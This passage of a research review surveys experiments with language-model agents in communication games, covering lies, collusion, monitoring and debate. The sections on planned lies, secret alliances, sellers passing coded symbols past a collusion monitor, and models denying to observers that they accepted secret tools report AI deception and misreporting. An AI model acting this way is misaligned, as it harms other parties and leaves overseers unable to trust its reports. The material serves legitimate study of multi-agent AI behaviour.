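Researchers have run many of the same games with language models in place of students. Each agent receives a prompt with the rules, the payoffs and an instruction to maximise its own score. The software collects the agents' messages, shows them to the group, and then prompts each agent for its move. No money is at stake, and small changes in the prompt can greatly change the result.

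### One word before the hunt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four agents play a Stag Hunt. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. If anyone hunted hare, the stag hunters got nothing and each hare hunter got 3. In one version, every agent first sent a single word to the whole group. The agents ran on four open models from 2024: Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.

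When the four agents ran on four different models, messages raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 per cent. Groups of two pairs, with each pair from one model family, cooperated 52.2 per cent of the time without messages and 100 per cent of the time with them. The most common word, "stag", made up 73 per cent of messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, probably because they don't name an action.

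The payoffs give players no reason to mislead each other, as in the simpler two-player Stag Hunt. Hunting stag is riskier with four players, however, because the 30 per cent threshold now applies to the chance that all three others hunt stag. If they choose independently, each must hunt stag with a probability of about 67 per cent to reach it. The result therefore supports the prediction that talk improves coordination when the speaker has no reason to mislead, but it doesn't test Aumann's objection.

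The size of the effect is less certain. Madmoun and Lahlou don't say how many Stag Hunts they ran. The message prompt also told agents to send a word that would help them coordinate, a hint that agents without messages didn't receive. In a later repetition with the same models, all four agents hunted stag in 77 per cent of rounds.

### One agent that always lies

That repetition comes from *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), which ran 20 games of five rounds in each condition. In one condition, a script that always said "stag" and then hunted hare replaced one of the four agents. The group never caught a stag in these games, but this follows from the rules, since catching a stag takes all four players.

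The other three agents hunted stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round, 43 per cent in the second and 38 per cent in the fifth. They could see who had hunted hare, and as long as that agent continued, they would have done better to hunt hare too. Mixtral and DeepSeek agents usually switched to hare for good and earned 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama agents usually went back to hunting stag and earned 0.45. After four rounds of failure, one Qwen agent wrote that the repeated cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust among the players".

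Continuing to hunt stag made more sense when the script hunted hare only half the time, because it was then worth 5 points on average if the other two agents also hunted stag. The three agents hunted stag 61 per cent of the time, but the whole group succeeded in only 12 per cent of rounds. The script earned 2.64 points a round and the agents 2.37.

Some agents were too suspicious. When El Mir and colleagues added GPT-4o to the groups, it faced a scripted liar in 27 games and hunted hare in the first round of 12 of them, before anyone had broken a promise. In one case, all four words were some form of "stag", and the agent wrote that the different capitalisation could be a sign of uncertainty.

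### Telling agents what they can't see

El Mir and colleagues also ran games without a liar in which they limited whose words each agent could see. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In a star, a central agent saw everyone's words and the others saw only the central agent's. The table shows how often all four agents hunted stag.

| Who sees the words | Agents told who sees what | Agents not told |
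|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation failed because agents reasoned about what the hidden messages might contain, not because they lacked the information. The missing messages alone do not easily explain the failure. In the star, every agent still hears the central agent's announcement, and an announcement from one player was enough to help the human pairs in Cooper and colleagues' Stag Hunt.

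But the two columns differ in more than the announcement. The prompts for agents that were not told about the limits mentioned only "a group of players" without giving the number, so an agent could not know that a word was missing. These prompts also left the hidden players' earlier moves out of the history. The prompts that announced the limits added the question "Is it safe to cooperate?"

In the top row, group success differed by 30 percentage points even though nobody's words were hidden, which shows that this wording matters. Group success was 77 per cent in the original version of the game, which gave the number of players but didn't say who could see the words. It was 100 per cent in a version that differed only in leaving out the number. The other changes may also explain much of the gap in the ring and the star, since a question about safety matters more when some players are out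 of sight. An experiment would have to keep the rest of the prompt the same to isolate the effect of the announcement.

The right-hand column also doesn't show that hiding the limits is safe. As with a secret channel, the agents were responding to a different game from the one they were actually playing. They cooperated because they didn't know about the hidden player, and they would have been just as trusting if that player had said "hare".

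### Private plans and public announcements

An agent that says one thing and does another may have lied or changed its mind. To distinguish the two, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*When Agents Lie*, 2026) divided each round into three stages. Each of five agents first wrote a private plan. The agents then announced their actions to the group one after another, and finally each chose what to do. An agent broke its word if its action differed from its announcement, and it had planned the lie if its private plan also differed from the announcement.

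Each group played ten rounds, and after every round the agents saw everyone's action and rated how much they trusted one another. The table shows how often agents did something other than what they had announced when all five ran on the same model, with 20 groups for each model and game.

| Game and payoffs | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma:** the value of your own dish minus a fifth of the bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
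| **El Farol Bar:** going out pays 10 if at most two go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| **Tragedy of the Commons:** keep your catch of 0–5 fish, but everyone gets 0 if the total exceeds 15 | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma:** volunteers get 0; the others get 1 if anyone volunteers and −5 if nobody does | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| **Public Goods:** keep or contribute each of 5 tokens; a contributed token pays every player 0.3 | 26% | 20% | 88% |
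| **Weakest Link:** 3 × the lowest effort minus 2 × your own effort, from 0 to 5 | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was honest or dishonest in every game. The Weakest Link, which gave the lowest rates for GPT and Claude, works like the Minimum game that Blume and Ortmann ran with students. Claude agents announced and chose the highest effort in every round, earning the maximum of 5. Llama agents averaged 2.44 and GPT agents 0.62, so an open channel didn't guarantee coordination even where the players' interests were closely aligned.

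In the Diner's Dilemma, ordering the expensive dish is the dominant strategy. It raises a diner's payoff by 3.8 whatever the others order and lowers each of the others' payoffs by 1.2. Everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. GPT agents nearly always announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, as theory predicts. Claude agents all did the same in the first round, but then mostly announced the expensive dish. They became more honest but no more cooperative, and earned 2 in almost every round.

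Llama agents did the reverse, announcing the expensive dish but ordering the cheap one, and earned 2.99 a round. Breaking an announcement is therefore not always a way to exploit others. Llama's announcements in the El Farol game were just as unreliable but did more harm. Agents said they would go to the bar and then stayed home, so almost everyone earned nothing when two of them could have earned 10 each.

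Breaking an announcement can also be a sensible response to what others say. An agent that announces it will go out and then hears three others say the same should stay at home. In the El Farol game, about two-thirds of the announcements that GPT broke were ones it had not planned to break, according to its private plans. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the figure was about 95 per cent. In the Diner's Dilemma, more than 99 per cent of the announcements that GPT and Llama agents broke were planned lies. The models wrote these plans on request, and Shi and colleagues caution that the plans may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

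### Groups that mix models

In the Diner's Dilemma, a lone Llama agent earned much less than the GPT or Claude agents it was grouped with. When it spoke first in a group with four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 a round and they earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The Llama agent did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing all the announcements. Groups that mixed Claude and GPT agents showed no such gap, because both ordered the expensive dish.

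Shi and colleagues argue that Llama loses because it treats the other agents' announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. Their figures for Claude fit this explanation poorly. The four Claude agents broke only 14 per cent of their announcements, so they mostly said openly that they would order the expensive dish. The four GPT agents broke 79 per cent. If the majority always ordered the expensive dish, the payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about half the rounds with Claude and a third of the rounds with GPT. Llama therefore lost more with Claude, even though GPT deceived it more often.

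A simpler explanation is that Llama usually orders the cheap dish and kept doing so in a group that didn't share the habit. But that wouldn't explain why the Llama agents came out ahead by 2.85 a round when two of them joined three GPT agents.

A gap in earnings doesn't always mean that one side has exploited the other. In the El Farol game, a single Claude agent that spoke first in a group with four Llama agents earned 7.40 a round, while the Llama agents earned 0.04. Claude had the bar almost to itself because the Llama agents stayed at home, as they also did in all-Llama groups.

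### When agents can stay silent

The design of these games may encourage planned lies. In response to the planning prompt, each agent states separately what it will do and what it will say. It must then announce an action in every round, with no option to stay silent.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, removed both features. Agents running on GPT-5.4 gathered resources in a simulated settlement and could say anything or stay silent. The prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. Even so, about 29 per cent of messages were deceptive when the agents shared goals, compared with 22 per cent when they competed. The competing agents also talked less and hoarded resources.

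Most deception was impulsive among agents with shared goals, but among competitors, rounds with planned deception outnumbered rounds with impulsive deception by four to one. Depending on the group, 61 to 93 per cent of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message, because the agents withheld information instead.

This challenges how far the earlier results apply outside such games. The rates of broken announcements come from agents that had to announce something, and a study that counts only false messages would miss agents that hide what they know. Because the model and the task also changed, the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from being able to stay silent. But it suggests that a judge who checks every statement for lies may still miss much of the deception.

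### Talk between two agents

Two-player experiments allow cleaner comparisons with and without messages, though they can't show how talk works in a larger group. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had about 19,200 pairs of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) each play ten rounds of one of four games. In half of the pairs, each agent sent one sentence before every move, and neither saw the other's sentence until both had written one.

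Lorè and colleagues compared play with and without messages in 96 combinations of model, game and background story. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 combinations and increased it in five.

Much of this average comes from two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, their agents switched more than 90 per cent of the time, even in a game where one action was better whatever the other player did. Messages largely stopped this. With messages, Gemma agents switched only 14.5 percentage points less often, and Falcon agents only 8.3.

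Their Stag Hunt is also closer to Aumann's. Each player got 5 if both hunted stag. A hare hunter got 3 if the other player hunted stag and 1 if both hunted hare, so an agent planning to hunt hare had a reason to say "stag". Messages still raised the share of rounds in which both hunted stag by at least 26 percentage points. That counts against the strongest form of Aumann's objection, that such messages should have no effect. The study has no matching Stag Hunt without the motive to mislead, so it can't show whether that motive made the messages less effective. The agents also played repeatedly, so they could learn from each other's past actions as well as the messages.

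Messages also helped in a harder negotiation. In Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, two agents bought materials from a common pool for their private projects. If together they asked for more of any material than the pool contained, neither earned anything that round. Each agent could send up to five messages before buying. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

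| Agents' goals | Share of the best joint reward, without talk | With talk | Rounds with the best joint result, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In strong conflict | 18.0% | 63.2% | 33.0% |
| Fully compatible | 56.8% | 87.2% | 70.2% |

Every model had solved the same problems alone when it had all the information, so poor arithmetic does not fully explain the remaining failures. Pairs stuck to early proposals, settled for equal splits that earned less, or lost track of what they had agreed. Mixing models could help. When goals conflicted, a Claude agent paired with a GPT agent achieved 79.8 per cent of the best joint reward, compared with 63.7 per cent for two Claude agents and 68.2 per cent for two GPT agents.

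Talk was less useful in the battle of the sexes. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o agents learned to coordinate better without messages than with them. Llama agents did as well or better with messages in Vietnamese, but often slightly worse in English and Arabic. The results varied widely between runs, so the differences between languages may not be reliable. None of these experiments included a two-player zero-sum game, so they don't test the prediction that talk has no effect there.

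### Cooperation when defection is dominant

Buscemi and colleagues also ran the Prisoner's Dilemma, including single-round games, which test the prediction that talk doesn't raise cooperation when defection is dominant and the players never meet again. GPT-4o agents generally cooperated slightly less when they could talk, which is consistent with the prediction. Llama agents cooperated less in Vietnamese but, contrary to the prediction, more in Arabic and in most of the English games. The prompts told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, so the agents may have been acting out a character instead of maximising their payoffs.

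Talk can help more when a game is repeated. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Lorè and colleagues used, agents faced the same payoffs as the two firms setting prices in the earlier example, and they didn't know when the game would end. Messages raised cooperation by at least 18 percentage points. This is consistent with the theory, which allows for cooperation when the game has no known end.

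Cooperating more sometimes left agents worse off. Madmoun and Lahlou ran a public goods game in which four agents each received 20 tokens a round. The experimenters multiplied all contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so a contributor got back only 0.4 of each token contributed. Agents could then spend one token to punish another player by taking three from them. With one-word messages, contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent, but average earnings over the game fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. An agent would have ended with 200 if everyone had kept their tokens and punished nobody. Madmoun and Lahlou say that agents which signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

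At a multiplier of 4, messages increased contributions from 55 to 100 per cent. With four players, however, a contributor then gets back each token in full, so contributing loses nothing and keeping tokens is no longer dominant. A repetition with OpenAI models, in which contributions went from 0 to 100 per cent, used the same multiplier. It therefore shows that messages can help agents agree on something that benefits the group without losing anything themselves, but not that messages can overcome a temptation to defect.

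### Whether agents look ahead to the last round

The models differed in how they responded to repetition. In the Public Goods game from *When Agents Lie*, Claude agents contributed nothing on average in the first round and about 2.1 of their 5 tokens in the tenth. Llama's contributions fell from about 2 to 0.4, and GPT's were close to zero by the end. The prompts described in the paper don't include the number of rounds, so the agents had no known last round to plan for. Every group had an open channel, so the results don't isolate the effect of the announcements.

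In theory, players who know which round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the last should defect from the start. Madmoun and Lahlou describe three-round games, without messages, in which agents knew how many rounds remained. In one game between two agents, both cooperated early and defected in the last round. In a game with four agents, all of them cooperated at first and none did by the third round. A Mixtral agent explained that it defected because no later rounds remained in which cooperation could be reciprocated, but it had not applied this argument to the earlier rounds.

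Madmoun and Lahlou used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, to draw lessons from the short games, including advice to defect from the first round. They added these lessons to the agents' prompts for the ten-round public goods game with punishment. Those agents earned 153.6 tokens on average, compared with 211.7 for agents that had played no earlier games and 251.1 for agents that had played the same short games but received only bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully.

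None of these experiments varied the chance of another round, so they don't test whether agents cooperate more when future rounds are more likely. The results suggest that a known last round affects agents less than the theory predicts, unless a prompt explains the argument.

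## Language models with a private channel or an instruction to coordinate

Researchers can give language models a channel hidden from the other players and write a joint aim into the prompt, which they could not do with the people in the laboratory experiments.

Suppose two of six agents earn more after their operator opens a private channel between them, tells them to maximise their joint earnings, and warns that agents that earn too little will be switched off. The channel, the instruction or the pressure to earn could explain the increase. To separate their effects, an experimenter would need to compare groups that differ in only one of the three.

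No study has run every combination. Nakamura and colleagues varied the channel and the instruction to coordinate in cooperative tasks. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) offered secret tools to players in four-player games. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied sellers who could message one another.

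| Experiment | Private channel | Instruction to coordinate | Pressure to earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | With and without | Only together with the channel | Not varied |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | With and without, but the offer explains what the channel is for | Secret hints, without a channel | Varied only for the decision to accept a tool |
| Agrawal and colleagues | With and without | None | Only together with the channel |

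### A channel and nothing else

In Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, all the agents share one score. In one task, each agent acts for a software engineer and claims at most one job from a shared list. The group scores more for completing many jobs, especially urgent ones, and less if an engineer lacks the right skills or two agents claim the same job. Each agent knows only its own engineer's skills and free hours, so the agents talk for several rounds before choosing. In the other tasks, agents schedule meetings or move patients and supplies between hospital departments.

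The joint score is the sum of the agents' individual rewards. An agent's regret is the reward it missed by not making its best choice, given what the others chose. If it took a job worth 6 when it could have had one worth 8, its regret is 2. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside. If the coalition's two members have an average regret of 1 and the other four agents average 3, the coalition advantage is 2. Coalition advantage measures how much better the members did than the others, and it can be positive even when the joint score is unharmed.

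In the control group, all agents talked on one open channel. In a second group, two randomly chosen agents also shared a private channel, and nothing in their prompts suggested using it against the others. In a third group, the researchers also told the two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and had to maximise its joint reward. Another language model read the messages and scored them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. The table compares the second and third groups with the control group for 19 models.

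| Change from the control group | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 57.9% of models (11) | 78.9% of models (15) |
| Collusion score for messages rose by at least 1 | 10.5% of models (2) | 78.9% of models (15) |

A rise in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence that the channel alone matters. If the channel had no effect, about half the models would show a rise by chance. Eleven or more would do so about 32 per cent of the time, and 15 or more only about 1 per cent of the time.

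Nakamura and colleagues' own tests suggest the same. With the channel alone, coalition advantage rose by 0.31 on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. They then ran GPT-4.1-mini 50 times with and without the channel and found a significant rise of 2.18. But they chose that model because it had already shown a large effect, and they call the result exploratory.

The collusion score for messages did rise significantly, by 0.51 points, but this is a small change on a scale where 2 stands for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one private message given as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a job that suits it and suggests that its partner take another to avoid duplicates, which would look like good teamwork on the open channel.

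The private channel also gave the two agents more opportunities to talk. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the extra communication. In a further control group, the pair could have an extra channel that everyone can read.

The lack of a reliable gain fits the theory, because agents that care only about the joint score have no separate aim to pursue in private and no opponent who would benefit from overhearing them.

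### Telling the pair to coordinate

The instruction had a clearer effect than the channel, at least on what the agents wrote. Some of the increase in the collusion score may reflect the wording of the prompt, since agents told they belong to a secret coalition are likely to mention it. The comparison lacks a group with the instruction but no private channel, so it can't show the effect of the instruction alone.

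Agents often made plans they didn't carry out. In one test, Kimi K2 agents discussed how to favour their coalition but gained little. Nakamura and colleagues then let coalition members choose first, in case other agents had been taking the best jobs. The members still did no better, although better jobs were available. A short instruction to maximise the coalition's reward raised coalition advantage more than longer prompts that urged the agents to deceive and manipulate the others.

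In other runs, the allies received advice on how to persuade the rest of the group. The most reliable tactic was to present a poor choice as helpful to the agent being persuaded. Claiming authority or offering favours sometimes backfired because both allies went for the same job, which raised their regret to as much as 2.8 times its level without persuasion. Blue and Red also sometimes failed to coordinate despite talking privately.

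The hospital task comes closer to testing whether an instruction changes what agents aim for. Some allies were instructed to reduce the joint score even if their own rewards fell. When the coalition included the agent that distributed supplies, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for coalitions trying to raise their own rewards. The allies' own rewards also fell, so they weren't treating the instruction as a mere recommendation.

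This fits the prediction about instructions that change agents' aims. However, the agents cared about the hospital score only because an earlier part of the prompt told them to, so the result may show only that they prioritize the more specific of two instructions. When the coalition consisted only of departments, the same instruction raised overall regret to between 0.13 and 0.20 for GPT models, but regret stayed at 0.07 for Kimi K2. Departments had fewer ways to do damage, so the low figure does not necessarily mean that the Kimi agents refused.

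### Whether agents accept a private channel

Zeng and Rudzicz let agents decide whether to have a secret tool. One tool was a private channel to another player. The other gave both partners secret hints about how to play, but no way to talk. An agent that accepted an offer had to name a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Either agent could refuse without a penalty.

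Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. The next table shows how these two and four newer models responded when the offer still described a private, exclusive tool but left out the unfairness and the hostile language.

| Model | Channel, labelled unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, labelled unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
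|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A model's refusal of a tool labelled unfair is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse the same tool without the label, and someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to attach the label. The two models that originally refused did not simply accept any tool described in neutral wording. Offered two harmless tools with similar wording, Qwen always refused both, while Claude always refused one and accepted the other in 37 per cent of offers.

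Both partners had to consent, so one model could block an alliance that another proposed. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a channel, but only 30 per cent of those offers led to a working alliance. The figure for the hints was 3 per cent. GPT-4.1 usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude always declined.

### Who gains from a secret alliance

Zeng and Rudzicz then studied the effects of secret alliances in two games with small open models. In the first, Liar's Bar, each player holds five cards. A player places one to three cards face down and claims they all match the round's target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim. The loser of a challenge pulls the trigger of an imaginary revolver with one bullet in six chambers, and drops out if it fires. A player earns 2 points for catching a bluff or letting an honest play pass, and loses 1 for challenging an honest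 play.

In the second, Cleanup, players earn a point for each apple they collect. Pollution builds up in a river and eventually stops apples from growing, so somebody has to spend time cleaning. A player can also "zap" a neighbour, freezing them for five steps.

| Game and tool | Partners' average score, before and after | Other players' average score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.33 → 31.80 | 2.99 → 3.06 |
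| Liar's Bar, hints | 11.88 → 21.89 | 2.36 → 3.08 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.79 → 5.87 | 5.54 → 0.32 |
| Cleanup, hints | 6.35 → 6.61 | 6.19 → 0.06 |

In Liar's Bar, the partners gained a great deal and the others lost almost nothing, which is possible because the total number of points isn't fixed. The others averaged 2.99 points before the channel opened and 3.06 after. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that the channel harmed them, comparing the 3.06 with an average of 3.89 in runs without any tools, but the channel can't explain that gap because it existed before the channel opened.

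The partners told each other their cards in about 80 per cent of their messages and promised not to challenge each other in 74 per cent. Their challenge rate fell from 98 per cent to 31 per cent, and part of their gain may come from challenging less. The partners bluffed about 51 per cent of the time. Challenging every play by a player who bluffs this often earns $0.51\times2-0.49\times1=0.53$ points on average and risks the revolver. Letting every play pass earns $0.49\times2=0.98$ points without that risk. An agent would therefore do better never to challenge such a player, even without a pact. A control group that received public advice to challenge less would show how much the alliance contributed.

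In Cleanup, the other players' scores collapsed, but the partners gained little or nothing. Partners with a channel averaged 5.87 points, compared with 5.96 for the same two models over the same games in runs without tools. The average score of all four players fell by about half. The partners zapped no more often than before, but they may have stopped zapping each other and aimed only at outsiders.

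These results give limited support to the prediction that a private channel helps allies against opponents. Liar's Bar does not test the A, B and C game, because the partners are also rivals and were told, when offered the channel, to use it to coordinate against others. Nakamura and colleagues' agents received no such suggestion and did not reliably gain. The difference could come from the suggestion, the competitive game or the models. Zeng and Rudzicz also ran each condition only three times and treated games within a run as independent in their significance tests, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

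The hints work somewhat like a mediator's recommendations, since they link the partners' choices without letting them talk. In Liar's Bar, the partners gained about 10 points with hints and 21 with a channel. Advice on how to play can therefore help an alliance, but talking seems to have helped more in this game. In Cleanup, neither helped the partners much.

### Pressure to earn

Pressure can be as mild as a line in the prompt telling an agent to win as many points as possible. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed that line, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent, but it still accepted every offer of a private channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24 per cent for the hints and 68 per cent for the channel. The eight open models that the researchers ran on their own computers in the main experiment did not change their answers. The instruction therefore explains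 some of the willingness to collude, but only in some models.

Agrawal and colleagues applied much stronger pressure. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and no agent could trade more than one lot per round. All the agents had to make as much profit as possible. In most conditions, sellers could send one another messages that buyers couldn't read.

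In some sessions, each seller also received a message from its chief executive saying that management was tracking the average price of its trades and would decommission the seller if it failed to keep healthy profit margins. In others, the sellers knew that an overseer was reading their messages and that they could lose their licence for colluding. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

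| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 (385–919) |
| Chat | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 (381–521) |
| Chat and monitoring | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 (258–481) |
| Chat and pressure | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 (200–593) |
| Chat, monitoring and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 (326–579) |

Sellers tried to coordinate more when they could chat, and their asking prices moved closer together over the session. But their average total profit was lower with chat than without, although the wide intervals overlap. Dividing profit by the margin per lot gives an estimate of about 43 sales with chat and about 80 without, out of a possible 150. Sellers who could chat asked for higher prices, which buyers often refused to pay. By contrast, chat raised profits in the human markets that Fonseca and Normann studied.

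Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price and anything higher as a sign of collusion. That benchmark is questionable because, with five buyers and five sellers who each trade one lot, any price between $80 and $100 would let everyone trade. A price of $90 splits the gains equally, but sellers who bargain harder could get more without colluding.

Pressure had the largest effect on prices, but this doesn't show that it caused collusion. The chief executive's message made each seller's survival depend on its average price, so a seller had reason to hold out for a high price whatever the others did, even if it sold less. Sellers under pressure showed strong signs of coordination before they could have received any messages from each other. No sessions applied pressure without chat, so we can't tell whether the sellers needed to talk at all.

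### Watching the channel

Monitoring lowered the average price when sellers were not under pressure. If the overseer found clear signs of collusion, it limited every later message to five characters. Some sellers kept communicating with symbols such as "~" and "↓", which could mean "hold the price" and "lower it". The experiment can't show whether prices fell because of the warning, the overseer's attention or the shorter messages. When sellers were under pressure, prices were almost the same with or without monitoring.

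A monitor worked better in Nakamura and colleagues' job-allocation task, where it read the private messages of two agents instructed to collude and reported any deals to the rest of the group on the open channel. Over 40 paired runs, average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. In a separate test with the meeting task, agents spread a false claim that someone was unavailable. Eight of 40 agents believed it, but none did when they could see that person's real calendar.

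Neither result tests the prediction that allies keep their advantage when an opponent knows about their channel but can't read it. The monitor revealed what the allies had said, which removed the privacy the theory relies on. In the other experiments, the outsiders didn't know the channel existed. An experimenter could test the prediction by telling them about the channel without revealing the messages.

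Operators should not rely on agents to disclose a private channel themselves. When the four newer models had accepted a secret tool, Zeng and Rudzicz asked them to report publicly whether they had done so. The models denied it in 72 of 456 reports, and kept the tool in 65 of those cases. Almost all the denials came when the observer could see only the report, not the record of the decision. Claude Sonnet 5 denied accepting the tool in every such case, and it often denied accepting harmless tools too. Claude Opus 5 never denied it, while the two GPT models sometimes did.

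Closing or reading private channels also does nothing about messages hidden in an open transcript, like those in Holland and colleagues' model.

### When the incentive ends

Removing the incentive to collude may not end behaviour agents have already learned. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that each checked a piece of code and then judged the other's work. A rule forbade them to accept the work without seeing the other agent's complete log. But the logs never fitted into the agents' 200-character messages, so the only way to obey was to reject everything. Each correct judgement earned 10 points, and accepting usually earned more. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted.

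For each of three models, he saved 15 histories, each at a point where a pair of agents had accepted together twice. He then continued each history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the episodes that followed.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
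| The reward continued, with a 10-point penalty and an explanation of the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stopped and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward started the behaviour and memory kept it going. It is less clear whether this was collusion, because an agent's reward depended on its own judgement and not on whether its partner also broke the rule, so neither needed an agreement. When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one agent with a newcomer that had no memory, the remaining agent still accepted between 56 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while the newcomer never did. This looks more like a habit each agent had learned than a bargain between them. Fonseca and Normann's human firms also kept colluding after their chat ended, but each firm's profit depended on what the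 others did.

Replacing one agent was even less effective while the reward continued. In 69 of 90 runs with a newcomer from a different model, the pair accepted together twice more within five episodes. The behaviour therefore didn't depend on shared weights, and neither did the alliances in Liar's Bar and Cleanup, which formed between different models. These results don't test the prediction about coordination from shared weights, because the agents had a reward or a private tool that helped them coordinate.

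Of the remedies that left the agents' memory intact, making the rule possible to follow worked best. Cahyono removed the message limit so that the complete logs could get through, then planted faulty work. Agents that had been accepting unverified work now read the logs and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

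## Debates among language models

The sellers and card players in the previous experiments could gain at one another's expense. In multi-agent debate, several language models work on the same question and normally have no reason to mislead one another.

Each model first answers alone and explains its reasoning. The software then shows it the other models' responses and asks for an updated answer. After a few rounds, a majority vote or another model acting as judge decides the group's answer.

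Debating language models differ from the committees in voting theory, whose members hold private evidence and may want different verdicts. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) points out that debating models usually all see the same question and evidence. Their first answers still differ, because models know different things and choose their words partly at random, so an answer works somewhat like a juror's private signal. But when the answers are equally reliable, exchanging them honestly gives the group no more information than a majority vote would. Debate can improve on the vote only if the arguments help models find mistakes.

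### Debate compared with a plain vote

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested debate in groups of three agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each of five runs, the agents answered 100 questions from each of three tests. The table gives the percentage of majority votes that were correct before and after two rounds of debate, for six of the ten groups.

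| Group | Everyday reasoning | Exam questions | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

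Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on everyday reasoning, in seven on the exam questions and in four on maths. Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. The losses were larger when two Llama agents debated with a weaker Mistral agent, even though they outnumbered it. But three Llama agents also did worse after debating one another, so a weak member isn't the only cause.

Wynn and colleagues report that agents often gave up a right answer after reading the others' reasoning, and tended to agree with a flawed argument instead of challenging it. When two Llama agents and a Mistral agent debated the exam questions, accuracy fell from 51.8 to 43.6 per cent. This is a net change, so debate must have turned at least eight right verdicts in every hundred into wrong ones, and more if it also corrected some errors.

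Agents in a debate also get extra turns to think, which could change their answers even if nobody else spoke. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, controlled for this by giving some agents the same number of turns without showing them the others' responses. Each debate used three copies of the same model. For two of the three models, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote among agents that hadn't talked. The gain for the third was smaller and inconclusive.

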